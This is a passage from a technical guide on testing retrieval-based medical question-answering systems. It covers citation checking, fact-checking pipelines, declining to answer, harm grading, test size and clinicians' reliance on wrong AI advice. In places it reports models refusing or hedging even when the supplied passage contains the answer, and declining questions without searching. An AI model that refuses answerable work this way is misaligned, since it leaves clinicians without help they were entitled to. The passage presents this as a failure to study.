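The earlier break-even formula, with a for accuracy when the search succeeds and b for accuracy when it fails, shows how these differences affect the value of a better search. If a and b stay the same, raising the hit rate by some amount changes the overall accuracy by

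change in accuracy = change in hit rate × (a − b)

Suppose a new embedding model raises the hit rate by 0.12. If a − b is 0.6, accuracy rises by 0.12 × 0.6 = 0.072, or 7.2 percentage points. If a − b is 0.02, accuracy rises by 0.12 × 0.02 = 0.0024, or 0.24 points. Over 1,000 questions, that is 72 more correct answers in the first case and two or three more in the second.

The German system was closer to the first case. Its search found the needed passage for 74.7% of the machine-written questions. If it did equally well on the clinical questions, and GPT-4o-mini got 20% right when the search failed, the model must have answered about 70% correctly when the search succeeded to reach 57.6% overall. That makes a − b about 0.5. Even for this system, switching to BM25, which had a hit rate of 82.0%, would have added only about 3.7 points, or three correct answers out of 85, and removed a small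 part of the errors.

GPT-4o in the Yale-led evaluation was closer to the second case. Its statements were true 97.1% of the time when they cited relevant passages and 95.2% when they cited irrelevant ones, a difference of about 0.02. The difference only roughly estimates a − b, because the model may have cited different kinds of passages for easy and difficult statements.

A small a − b can have two opposite causes. A strong model may have a high b because it learned most of the answers in training, and a weak model may have a low a because it can't use the right passage when it gets one. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) found the second problem when it supplied correct passages for general, non-medical questions. Of the failures of a model with seven billion parameters, 61% had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and 24% were refusals or hedges even though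 the passage contained the answer. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* considers both explanations for why retrieval didn't help its small models, and can't rule out either. A developer can tell the two causes apart by supplying the right passages by hand and comparing accuracy with and without them. If accuracy is high both times, the model had already learned the answers, and if it is low both times, the model needs replacing or further training.

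### Whether the findings hold for newer models

All the language models in the German study and the Yale-led evaluation date from 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated either study with current models, although some later work comes close.

The later study most similar to the German one is the oral cancer study by Vollmer and colleagues, which included GPT-5. They repeated their comparison on 20 questions from a second German guideline, about jaw damage caused by certain bone drugs. On average across the models, retrieval raised the score by 1.07 points out of 5 and reduced the share of answers with fabricated or contradicted content from 40% to 4%. Retrieval can therefore still help newer models with specific guideline questions, even though GPT-5 gained little accuracy on the main oral cancer set.

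Nourbakhsh and colleagues provide the largest later comparison for the Yale-led evaluation. Their results support the view that finding relevant passages is often not enough. But the models they tested also date from 2024, and they acknowledge that they didn't directly measure how the models used the evidence. The Zanzibar project includes a newer and much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B. Given the same instructions as the small model, it included 42% of the key facts with retrieval, while the largest models tested without retrieval included 42% to 44%.

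Newer models may change the share of wrong answers caused by search in two ways. A model that reads passages better makes fewer errors after a successful search, so search causes a larger share of the errors that remain. But if the model also knows more medicine, it is more likely to answer correctly when search misses the passage, so each miss does less harm. A developer who changes the language model should therefore trace a new sample of wrong answers before spending more on search.

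## Checking that an answer follows from its sources

Tracing an error afterwards is too late to help the patient it affected, so a system can also check each answer before the doctor sees it by comparing every statement with its cited source. A statement fails this check if its source does not exist, does not support it, supports it only for a different kind of patient, or includes a condition that the answer leaves out.

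Suppose the doctor of the 74-year-old with the narrowed carotid artery receives an answer made of five statements, each with a citation.

| Statement in the answer | What the cited source contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery should take place as soon as possible, 3 to 14 days after the episode | The same advice, for a narrowing of 70–99% after a transient ischemic attack | Supported |
| Stenting may be considered instead | This wording, but only if the patient's surgical risk is normal | Condition left out |
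| Both procedures require a finding that points to a raised risk of stroke | This requirement, for patients without symptoms | Wrong patient |
| The CREST-2 trials found surgery safer than stenting | Separate comparisons of each procedure with drug treatment | Not supported |
| A 2024 registry study confirmed this | Nothing, because there is no such study | Source does not exist |

Checking only that each source exists would pass four of the five statements. Reading the sources would leave three, comparing them with the patient's record would leave two, and looking for missing conditions would leave one. Published studies stop at different steps, so their error rates are hard to compare.

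A single search exposes the invented study. The false requirement is harder to spot because it does appear in the guideline, and it is more dangerous because the doctor might order more scans while the 14-day window closes.

Checkers also need rules for unclear cases. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of AI research reports, has a model give one verdict on the citation and another on whether the statement is true, so a bad citation still fails when a different source supports the statement. A source that supports only part of a statement counts as partial support. If the model cannot open a source, it records insufficient material, not a contradiction.

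### How often the cited source supports the statement

The best-known measurements come from SourceCheckup, a tool that writes medical questions, collects a language model's answers, splits them into statements and has another model check each statement against the cited sources. The preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), reports that GPT-4's verdicts matched a panel of doctors' 88% of the time. The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers seven models and 800 questions. Depending on the model, the sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of answers.

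GPT-4o with web search did better, but about 30% of its statements were still unsupported, and nearly half its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. If unsupported statements were spread at random, only 17% of five-statement answers (0.7⁵) would be fully supported. The actual share was over half, so unless most answers were very short, the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of them. Checking one statement per answer would therefore miss many unsupported statements.

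Those models are now old, and some newer systems that search rarely invent sources. In the first Düsseldorf study, invented sources still appeared in 14% of GPT-4o's answers with the guideline store. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) checked 4,863 citations by three recent open-weight models that used search tools to answer unsolved biomedical research questions. Only 0.7% of the citations were fabricated, but a judge model rated 15.9% of the real ones as not supporting the attached claim. A second judge rated 10.6% that way. In one case, a model gave a roughly correct figure for how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked but cited an eye study that never mentions vaccines.

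Even these rates may overstate how well the citations support the claims, because they count partial support as a pass. The first judge rated only 37% of the real citations as fully supporting the claim. But the judges read only titles and abstracts, so they may have missed supporting details in the full text. Non-experts who spot-checked a sample flagged fewer bad citations than the judges did, and medical experts have not yet reviewed the citations.

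Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, did much worse in September 2026. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions and used an automatic classifier to compare the overviews with the pages they cited. The classifier classified 47.1% of the cited statements as supported by those pages, but it was too strict. In a sample of 100 statements, it disagreed with human reviewers on 19, and in 16 of these the reviewers found support it had missed. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 56.7%.

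That figure covers only the statements that had a citation to a page the software could read, about half of the total. Another 20.8% of the overviews' statements were factual but had no citation. Overviews with no sources were also more common for questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as high-risk (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). One overview included advice for a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.

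Readers are unlikely to notice when citations don't support an answer. Overviews with any citations had an average of 8.5, and *Verified Misguidance* (2026) cites earlier research in which more citations made an answer seem more credible, whether or not they supported it.

Evidence on products for clinicians is thinner. Lotan and colleagues confirmed no fabricated references in OpenEvidence but did not test whether the references supported its answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians rated OpenEvidence above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for source quality and verifiability in two of the analyses, one of them restricted to OpenEvidence users. These ratings reflect how easy an answer seems to verify, but do not measure how often the cited sources support its statements.

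Quoting a source makes a claim easier to check but does not guarantee that the quotation supports it. *Evidotes* (2026) describes a health information tool that shows quotations beside its claims. In a software check, 96.7% of the quotations were faithful to the source. A doctor then reviewed 50 claims with faithful quotations and judged that individual quotations directly supported 43 of them. Five of the other seven combined information from several sources. Checking one quotation at a time will tend to reject such claims even when the combination is sound.

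### Splitting an answer into single facts

A long sentence can be half right, so some systems split an answer into atomic facts, the smallest statements that make sense on their own. "Surgery should take place within 14 days, and stenting is an alternative if surgical risk is normal" would become two facts. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, a study published in September by a team at the Technical University of Munich, built such a checker into a retrieval system:

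1. GPT-4o answers the question from seven retrieved guideline passages.
2. It splits the answer into facts, typically seven.
3. For each fact, the system retrieves seven new passages, and GPT-4o marks the fact true or false. It may also use the question itself as evidence, so that it does not reject details about the patient that no guideline contains.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each false fact and checks it again, up to three times.
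5. It rewrites the whole answer with the corrected facts.

People with medical training reviewed the results for 215 questions, including 65 from the Düsseldorf neurology set.

| Questions | Faulty facts caught | Flagged facts that were faulty | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on prostate cancer, used to tune the system | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| 60 on prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
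| 40 real cases from a tumor board | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 65 on neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The 78% comes from the questions the team used to refine the prompts. On the other three sets, the checker missed about half of the faulty facts.

The "up to a 50% overall answer improvement" reported in the abstract means that half of the tumor board answers got better, not that answers became 50% better. The tumor board cases came from a hospital meeting where specialists plan cancer treatment. Their answers contained about 13 facts each, compared with seven to nine in the other sets, so the checker had more to correct. Only one person rated these answers, under a physician's supervision, whereas four physicians rated the 60-question set without knowing each other's verdicts.

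The abstract also reports an 80% hallucination detection rate, but in the published results that figure is for a different model, MedGemma 27B, on the tuning questions. GPT-4o detected 50% of hallucinations on those questions, 38% and 25% on the two other cancer sets, and none on the neurology questions. These percentages are based on very few hallucinations. In the tuning set, about 1% of the 428 facts were hallucinations, so 50% may mean two out of four.

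By a rough calculation from the tumor board figures, such a checker removes about 40% of the errors. Suppose 60 of 1,000 facts are faulty. The checker catches 46% of these, or about 28, and repairs nearly all of them. It also wrongly flags about 1% of the 940 correct facts, or about nine, and introduces errors into one or two of these when it rewrites them. About 35 faulty facts remain.

When GPT-4o caught more errors, it also raised more false alarms. Without worked examples in its prompts, it caught 44% of faulty facts, and 95% of the facts it flagged were faulty. With four examples per prompt, it caught 78%, but only 61% of the facts it flagged were faulty. Vladika and colleagues accepted the false alarms because the rewriting step can discard them. This worked for GPT-4o on the tuning questions, where it introduced no errors into the facts it had wrongly flagged. Llama 3 70B introduced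 errors into half of the facts it had wrongly flagged. OpenBioLLM, a medically trained version of Llama, made 10% of answers worse and only 4% better.

The whole process uses about ten times as many tokens as writing the answer alone, and a simpler method called self-refine sometimes works as well. In self-refine, the model criticizes its own answer and rewrites it without checking each fact against the guidelines. On an automatically graded set of guideline questions, self-refine raised GPT-4o's score by 2.9 points and fact-checking raised it by 1.1. For three recent Gemini models, the two methods did about equally well. Fact-checking was clearly better for the small Llama 3.2 3B, with a gain of 4.4 points compared with 0.8 for self-refine. Unlike self-refine, fact-checking also links each fact to a guideline passage. When GPT-4o picked the best passage for a fact, its first choice was right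 75% of the time.

### When the checker repeats the error

Vladika and colleagues' checker searches the same collection with the same embedding model as the system that wrote the answer. It uses the fact being checked as a new query, which made it more accurate than reusing the original passages. But a fact taken from the wrong passage tends to resemble that passage, so the new search may retrieve it again.

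Suppose the answer for the 74-year-old contains the weaker wording meant for patients without symptoms. In simplified form, the fact and the two guideline passages might be:

- **Fact:** Surgery should be considered.
- **Wrong passage:** Surgery should be considered in patients without symptoms.
- **Right passage:** Surgery should be performed in patients with symptoms.

With the word-count embeddings from the earlier examples, the fact shares four words with the wrong passage and scores 4/√(4 × 8) = 0.71. It shares three with the right passage and scores 3/√(4 × 8) = 0.53. If the checker reads only the top passage, it will probably approve the fact. If it reads seven, those may include both passages, but it still has to take into account that the patient has had symptoms, which the fact no longer includes.

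The size of the problem depends on how often the two searches fail together. Suppose the first search leads the model to a wrong answer on 100 of 1,000 questions. If the checker's search also fails on 10% of questions, independently of the first, the doctor will see about ten wrong answers marked as verified. If it fails on 90 of the same 100 questions, the doctor will see 90.

An outdated collection causes the same problem whatever the search method. If the collection still contains the 2007 ME/CFS guideline, the checker can approve an answer that recommends graded exercise therapy, or "correct" an answer that rightly advised against it.

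A second check helps only if it differs from the first at the step where the error occurred. *FActBench* (2025) accepts a fact only when two checking techniques both support it, one based on a model trained to compare pairs of texts and the other on a language model's reasoning. This can reduce reading errors, but both techniques can still accept an error if they rely on the same wrong passage. To catch search errors, the checker should use a different search method from the system's, such as BM25 if the system uses dense retrieval, and filter by facts from the patient's record. The developer should also test the checker on answers with known search errors, because tests on randomly chosen answers may not show that it misses them.

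### Declining to answer

If the passages do not contain the answer, the safest response may be to say so. Before writing an answer, the system can use a separate model to check whether the passages contain everything the question requires. For the 74-year-old, that would include a recommendation for patients with symptoms, the time window and the conditions for stenting. This check is better than a fixed cut-off on cosine similarity, because a passage about the wrong patients can score highly. The system can also check the answer after writing it, and withhold it if the passages do not support its main statement.

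*Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that separates whether the retrieved text is sufficient from whether the model uses it correctly. A model can misread sufficient passages, so checking the passages before it writes does not replace checking the answer afterwards.

In an invented example, a system answers all of 1,000 questions with a 12% error rate, giving 120 wrong answers. If it instead declined the 200 questions with the weakest evidence, and its error rate on the other 800 fell to 5%, it would give 40 wrong answers but leave 200 questions unanswered.

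| Policy | Right answers | Wrong answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 880 | 120 | 0 |
| Decline the 200 with the weakest evidence | 760 | 40 | 200 |
| Decline 200 at random | 704 | 96 | 200 |

Declining the 200 questions with the weakest evidence prevents 80 wrong answers and loses 120 right ones. If a wrong answer does harm h and a refusal does harm c, the policy is worthwhile when 80h > 200c, meaning that a wrong answer is more than 2.5 times as bad as a refusal. Most clinicians would probably accept that this is true for a drug dose. If the system declined questions at random, a wrong answer would have to be more than eight times as bad, so the value of declining depends on how well the system recognizes weak evidence.

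The patients in the 200 refused cases still need a decision. If their doctors look up the answers themselves and get 10% wrong, the total rises from 40 wrong answers to 60. If the doctors get 40% wrong, perhaps because they are in a hurry or have no other source, refusing has prevented no errors. The nurses in Zanzibar could have been in that position when the assistant told them to see a doctor.

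Models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. In Jeong's test, DeepSeek-V4 declined 0.8% of 1,969 questions and GLM-5.1 declined 26.2%. On a harder set, the rates were 62% and 69%, and the models did not use their search tools on a similar share of questions. Declining to settle an unsolved question can be right, but a refusal without a search gives the doctor no information about the evidence. A system that declines should therefore tell the doctor what it searched and what was missing. Often it can still answer part of the question. If the passages give the time window for surgery but not the conditions for stenting, the system can give the time window and say that the conditions are missing.

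### Showing sources that disagree

When the evidence is plentiful but contradictory, the answer should give each position with its source, date and patient group, and explain the disagreement if the sources allow it. For a patient *without* symptoms, it might say that the 2020 German guideline recommends surgery over stenting, but that the later CREST-2 trials found a significant benefit from adding stenting to drug treatment and none from adding surgery. It should also say that the trials did not compare the two procedures directly. A doctor can act on that answer more safely than on one that blends the two sources or uses only the one ranked first.

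Many apparent conflicts disappear once the answer states who or what each source studied. Krishna and colleagues give an example about vitamin D and falls in older adults, in which one source reports fewer falls with vitamin D plus calcium and another reports more falls with a high dose once a year. The answer "the evidence on vitamin D is mixed" omits the difference in dose, which could matter most to the patient.

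An answer can also exaggerate how much evidence is on one side by counting several papers from a single trial as separate evidence. Krishna and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the main report of a trial of erenumab, a migraine drug, and then either a later analysis of the same trial or a report of a separate one. The model correctly identified the independent study in all ten attempts when asked to, but when asked to weigh the evidence, it counted the later analysis as independent confirmation in all five attempts. The same happened with an asthma drug and a kidney disease treatment.

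In two further examples, telling GPT-5.5 to group the papers by trial reduced this error from four attempts in five to none. These are only a few claims, and repeated attempts on the same text measure a model's consistency rather than how common the error is in practice. Still, labeling each paper with its trial registration number takes little effort, and it lets the model write "two reports of one trial" where it would otherwise write "two studies."

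A checker should not penalize an answer merely because its sources conflict. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical answer checker whose criteria allow an answer to set a source aside if the supplied material justifies it, for instance because the source studied different patients. But rejecting the opposing evidence does not by itself prove the answer's own conclusion, so the checker separately judges whether that conclusion is supported.

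### Errors that source checking misses

An answer that follows from its sources can still be wrong. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well an overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was by doctors' criteria. They measured both with automated tools, whose errors could have hidden a weak relationship. Even so, there is good reason to expect support and accuracy to differ, since sources can be unreliable and a true statement can cite a page that doesn't support it.

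Even if every fact in an answer passes the check, the answer can still omit important information. The overviews earned only 21.6% of the available points for completeness, which covered key steps, caveats and warning signs. Finding such omissions requires a list of what the answer should contain, like the must-have statements in the Yale-led evaluation.

Faulty reasoning is the hardest kind of error to catch. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested 11 models and counted an output as a hallucination if it was wrong, illogical or unsupported in a way that could change a clinical decision. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced these errors in most comparisons. Physicians examined the errors that remained and attributed 64–72% of them to mistakes about cause or timing rather than missing knowledge. The project's web page, *Medical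 Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, lists putting the events of a case in order among the models' tasks. That task would bring out errors of timing, so the share may be lower in ordinary use.

A test case from 2026 shows how such an error gets past a source check. A patient with a dry cough was taking enalapril, an ACE inhibitor for high blood pressure, but the cough had begun before the first dose. Several models blamed the drug anyway, and HLTH (2026) reports that some advised stopping it. The record shows that the patient has a cough and takes enalapril, and any pharmacology text confirms that ACE inhibitors can cause a dry cough. A source check would pass each of these facts, even though the drug could not have caused a cough that began before the patient took it.

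Asking the model to check its own reasoning does not reliably correct errors. *Clinical AI Cough Test Exposes Timeline Reasoning Failures* reports that some models repeated the mistake even after a prompt to build a timeline and challenge their first answer. Where the record contains dates, ordinary software can compare them instead. It could flag any answer that attributes a symptom to a drug the patient had not yet started, and leave the doctor to judge cases where dates are missing or vague.

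## Testing the system and its users before clinical use

Automated source checks miss some errors, and a retrieval test measures only the search, so clinicians need to grade the system's complete answers before it advises on real patients. The developer also needs to find out what users do when an answer is wrong, because a doctor who spots the error can still prevent harm.

### Building the test from real questions

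In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from written requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and they revised it in 2026. Physicians picked 149 candidates from 4,356 requests and changed incidental details so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then approved ten cases in each of ten specialties. Reviewers added missing information or adjusted the recommendations in 61% of cases, so the test cases are somewhat tidier than real requests.

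The test questions should stay unpublished, because a language model may otherwise learn the answers in training. Wu and colleagues released some cases and kept the rest private. To test the effect of leaked answers, they had two models memorize the public cases. Both then scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones.

The specialists also chose ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model did worse on the changed cases, though four commercial products that use retrieval declined less than the general models. A retrieval system needs this test because each added detail changes the question's embedding, and with it the passages the search returns.

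The test should mix short factual questions with patient cases, on which GPT-4o did worse in the Düsseldorf study. It should also run on the product clinicians will use. Wu and colleagues typed a subset of cases into several products by hand, and each product they had also tested through automated access scored lower when the cases were typed in, although the two tests took place at different times.

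### Grading possible harm

At least two clinicians should grade each answer independently, without knowing which system wrote it. They need separate grades for correctness and possible harm, because the two can diverge. These illustrative grades concern the 74-year-old with the narrowed carotid artery:

| Error in the answer | Correctness | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the wrong publication year for the guideline | One false statement | None |
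| Uses the weaker wording meant for patients without symptoms | Inaccurate | Moderate, if the doctor hesitates |
| Recommends surgery but leaves out the 14-day window | Nothing false | Severe, if a stroke occurs during the wait |

For each case, Wu and colleagues listed many actions a doctor might take, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 to 9 counts as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 1 to 3 counts as an error of commission. The potential harm is severe for ratings of 1 or 9, moderate for 2 or 8, and mild for 3 or 7. An error counts as severe only if it is severe by all three physicians' ratings.

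Depending on the system, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases contained a potentially severe error, and over 80% of these errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. The omission figure is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because the automated grader often counted a step as missing when the answer only implied it, and a doctor might have filled the gap.

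The four retrieval products had the lowest error rates, whereas general-purpose models performed better in the *Nature Medicine* comparison described earlier. Wu and colleagues did not test the same product with and without retrieval, so the companies' instructions to their models may explain part of the retrieval products' lead.

Agreement between graders needs care when harm is rare. Suppose two clinicians grade 1,000 answers, each marks 20 as dangerous, and they agree on ten of those. They agree on 98% of all answers, but on only ten of the 30 that either one marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

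κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.961, so κ is (0.98 − 0.961)/(1 − 0.961), or about 0.49. A developer should report this figure and have a third clinician review every disputed answer. Requiring unanimity, as Wu and colleagues did, keeps one strict grader from inflating the count but can leave out real dangers. If each of three physicians independently recognizes a severe error 90% of the time, all three will recognize it only 73% of the time.

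### Why a good average can hide dangerous answers

Errors often cluster in one disease or drug, where they barely change the average over all questions. Cortico reports that in its own diagnostic safety test, MedSafe-Dx, GPT-6 Astra missed 14 of the 640 serious cases (2.2%) but 11 of the 25 pancreatic cancers (44%). If those 25 are among the 640, the model missed only three of the other 615. With so few pancreatic cases, the 95% interval for that miss rate is wide, from about 27% to 63%, but even the low end is more than ten times the overall rate.

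If a guideline is missing from the collection, or its dosing table was garbled during extraction, the system may fail on nearly every question about that subject while its overall score stays high. The developer should therefore report results by disease, drug and patient group, and describe every severe error individually.

### How many questions are enough?

Suppose a test of n independent questions produces no harmful answer. If the true rate of harmful answers were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

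(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Questions with no harmful answer | 95% upper limit | Harmful answers this allows per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 1,130 |
| 130 | 2.3% | 230 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Finding no harmful answers in 130 questions, the size of the Düsseldorf set, is therefore weak evidence of safety. If one answer is harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.16% for 3,000 questions.

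Asking each of the 130 questions four times gives 520 answers, but it would be wrong to put 520 into the formula. If the search misses a passage on the first run, it will usually miss it on the next three. With m runs of each question and a correlation of ρ between runs, the answers are worth about

(number of questions × m) / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent questions. For m = 4 and ρ = 0.8, that is 520/3.4, or about 153. Repeated runs are still worthwhile because they reveal intermittent errors. If a question produces a dangerous answer a quarter of the time, one run has a 25% chance of exposing it and four runs have a 68% chance.

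The formula also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of those the system will receive. Extra questions on high-risk topics such as anticoagulants are useful, but their results should be reported separately.

The main obstacle is the graders' time. If two clinicians each spend three minutes on an answer, 3,000 answers take 300 hours. An automated grader can do a first pass. The one Wu and colleagues built matched physicians (κ = 0.80) about as well as physicians matched each other (κ = 0.78), but that comparison measured whether an answer contained particular actions, not how well the grader finds rare dangers. If a grader catches only 80% of harmful answers and finds none in n answers, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 3/(0.8n), or 0.125% for 3,000 answers.

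### Does a clinician's review catch the errors?

Developers often argue that rare errors are tolerable because a clinician reviews every answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this argument with a retrieval system for dermatology called CORA. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with its source passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own answer.

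The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right ones to wrong. Their response to CORA's advice depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported it.

| Situation | Desired response | A passage seemed supportive | No passage seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
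| CORA wrong, physician right at first | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When CORA was wrong and a passage seemed to support its answer, physicians who had known the right answer abandoned it about two-thirds of the time. That rate comes from only 23 decisions, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 83%. The physicians' own ratings determined whether a passage counted as supportive, so unsure physicians may have been readier both to call a passage supportive and to change their minds. Visible sources did not prevent these errors, but the study can't show that citations caused them because no group saw CORA's answers without sources.

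Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could have supported a wrong answer, so these passages must have been on the right topic without supporting the answer. The danger is greater in a badly maintained collection, such as one that still includes the 2007 ME/CFS guideline. That guideline fully supports offering graded exercise therapy, so a doctor who read the passage carefully would find nothing wrong with it.

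If a system gives 1,000 answers and 50 are wrong, about 33 wrong answers get through when reviewers accept 65% of them, compared with four when reviewers accept 8%. Reviewers in a clinic may do worse than CORA's because doctors often consult a system when they have no answer of their own to compare with the system's.

### Who follows wrong advice, and who resists it

Less experienced clinicians seem to be the most vulnerable to wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

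| Experience | Correct ratings with correct suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More recent work has found similar results. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomized simulation with 20 radiology residents, reports that more training greatly reduced the odds of following the AI uncritically (odds ratio 0.09), though the small sample makes the size of the effect uncertain. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than specialists do, and that people defer to AI more when an answer is hard to verify.

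*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized crossover trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted observations. Only 12 observations met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. The pathologists may have resisted wrong advice so well because they could easily check it against the tissue images in front of them, whereas a doctor who asks about a guideline may see only the passages that the system retrieved.

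Evidence from real consultations is also more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomized trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' information for specialists. Software could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who used the chatbot from those of doctors who didn't, which suggests that the doctors did not simply copy its assessments. But the trial included no deliberately wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a mistake.

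Warnings and explanations have not reliably protected clinicians from bad AI advice. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a randomized study in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect of biased advice. Chanda and colleagues cite another study in which flawed suggestions lowered physicians' accuracy even though they had received training about AI.

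Telling doctors to be more suspicious would also do some harm, because they already reject good advice. Wu and colleagues ran a randomized crossover study in which 101 generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for the NOHARM cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they left out many appropriate recommendations from the model. If they had included all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than they did, and higher than the model's own answers. A good review design therefore has to help doctors tell right advice from wrong, not just make them trust the system less.

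### Review designs and their costs

| Design | Error it could expose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source passage beside each statement | A dropped condition or the wrong patient group | Reading time |
| Date and status of the source | A withdrawn recommendation | Somebody must keep the status current |
| Doctor records an opinion first | Advice that contradicts sound judgment | An extra step, of little use if the doctor has no opinion |
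| Question about a missing fact | Advice for the wrong kind of patient | A longer exchange |
| Separate confirmation of doses | A tenfold dosing error | Interruptions that users learn to click through |

If an answer has five statements and a doctor takes 20 seconds to compare each with its passage, checking 30 answers a day takes 50 minutes. Few doctors will do that, so the screen should give priority to the statements that would change treatment. It should also show which patients the passage covers. In the carotid case, the heading "patients with symptoms" helps a doctor check the answer more than three further sentences about surgery would.

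A status flag such as "replaced in 2021" should appear only when something is wrong, or readers will stop noticing it. OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade feature goes further by giving a letter grade to the evidence behind a claim, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature grades medical evidence*. The grade may help a doctor recognize weak research, but strong evidence could still get a high grade even if it comes from patients unlike the one being treated.

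A system can prevent some errors by asking for missing facts before it searches. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that a framework raised one model's rate of asking appropriate clarifying questions from under 8% to 97%. For the carotid question, the system should ask whether the patient has had recent symptoms if the doctor hasn't mentioned any.

Interrupting a clinician to check a dose is justified because a single wrong digit can kill. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports research by Doximity, a clinical AI company, in which popular AI models got doses wrong, some of them dangerously, and Doximity's own checking tool did better. Doximity sells to clinicians and has an interest in that result. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* suggests requiring a clinician's acknowledgment before the software takes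 any further action, but a "confirm" button adds little if people press it automatically. A stronger check is to have the doctor enter the patient's weight and kidney function, then use ordinary software to calculate the permitted dose range.

MDCalc, a company known for its medical calculators, has launched a separate checking layer called CrossCover. According to *MDCalc CrossCover Verifies Clinical Generative AI* (Yesil, 2026), CrossCover removes identifying patient data from a question before it reaches the AI, and its CrossCheck feature compares the answer with established medical evidence. Yesil notes that this adds a step to the doctor's work and depends on the quality of its databases, but gives no figures for how many errors it catches or how many correct answers it wrongly flags.

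Even simple tasks are worth checking. MDCalc warns on its blog that language models can make serious mistakes when calculating a risk score. It also describes a resident who wants to send home a 65-year-old with a head injury because the Canadian CT Head Rule is "negative," although that rule treats an age of 65 or over as high risk. A calculator that requires the patient's age would catch this. The check is weaker when one language model judges another. Lange, quoted by Managed Healthcare Executive, warns that the field then "ends up cross-checking hallucinations rather than catching them."

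Developers should test each of these designs before clinical use, even if it seems plausible. Chanda and colleagues cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure. In a better test, the developer gives clinicians simulated cases with planted errors and randomly assigns the clinicians to different screens. Some wrong answers should cite a passage on the right topic, some an outdated passage and some nothing. The developer then records how many wrong answers clinicians accept, how many right ones they reject and how long they take.

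Such a test needs about 93 independent decisions on wrong answers for each design to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 35% to 55% in the share of wrong answers caught. It needs more if each doctor sees several planted errors, because one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other.

### Patients have less to check against

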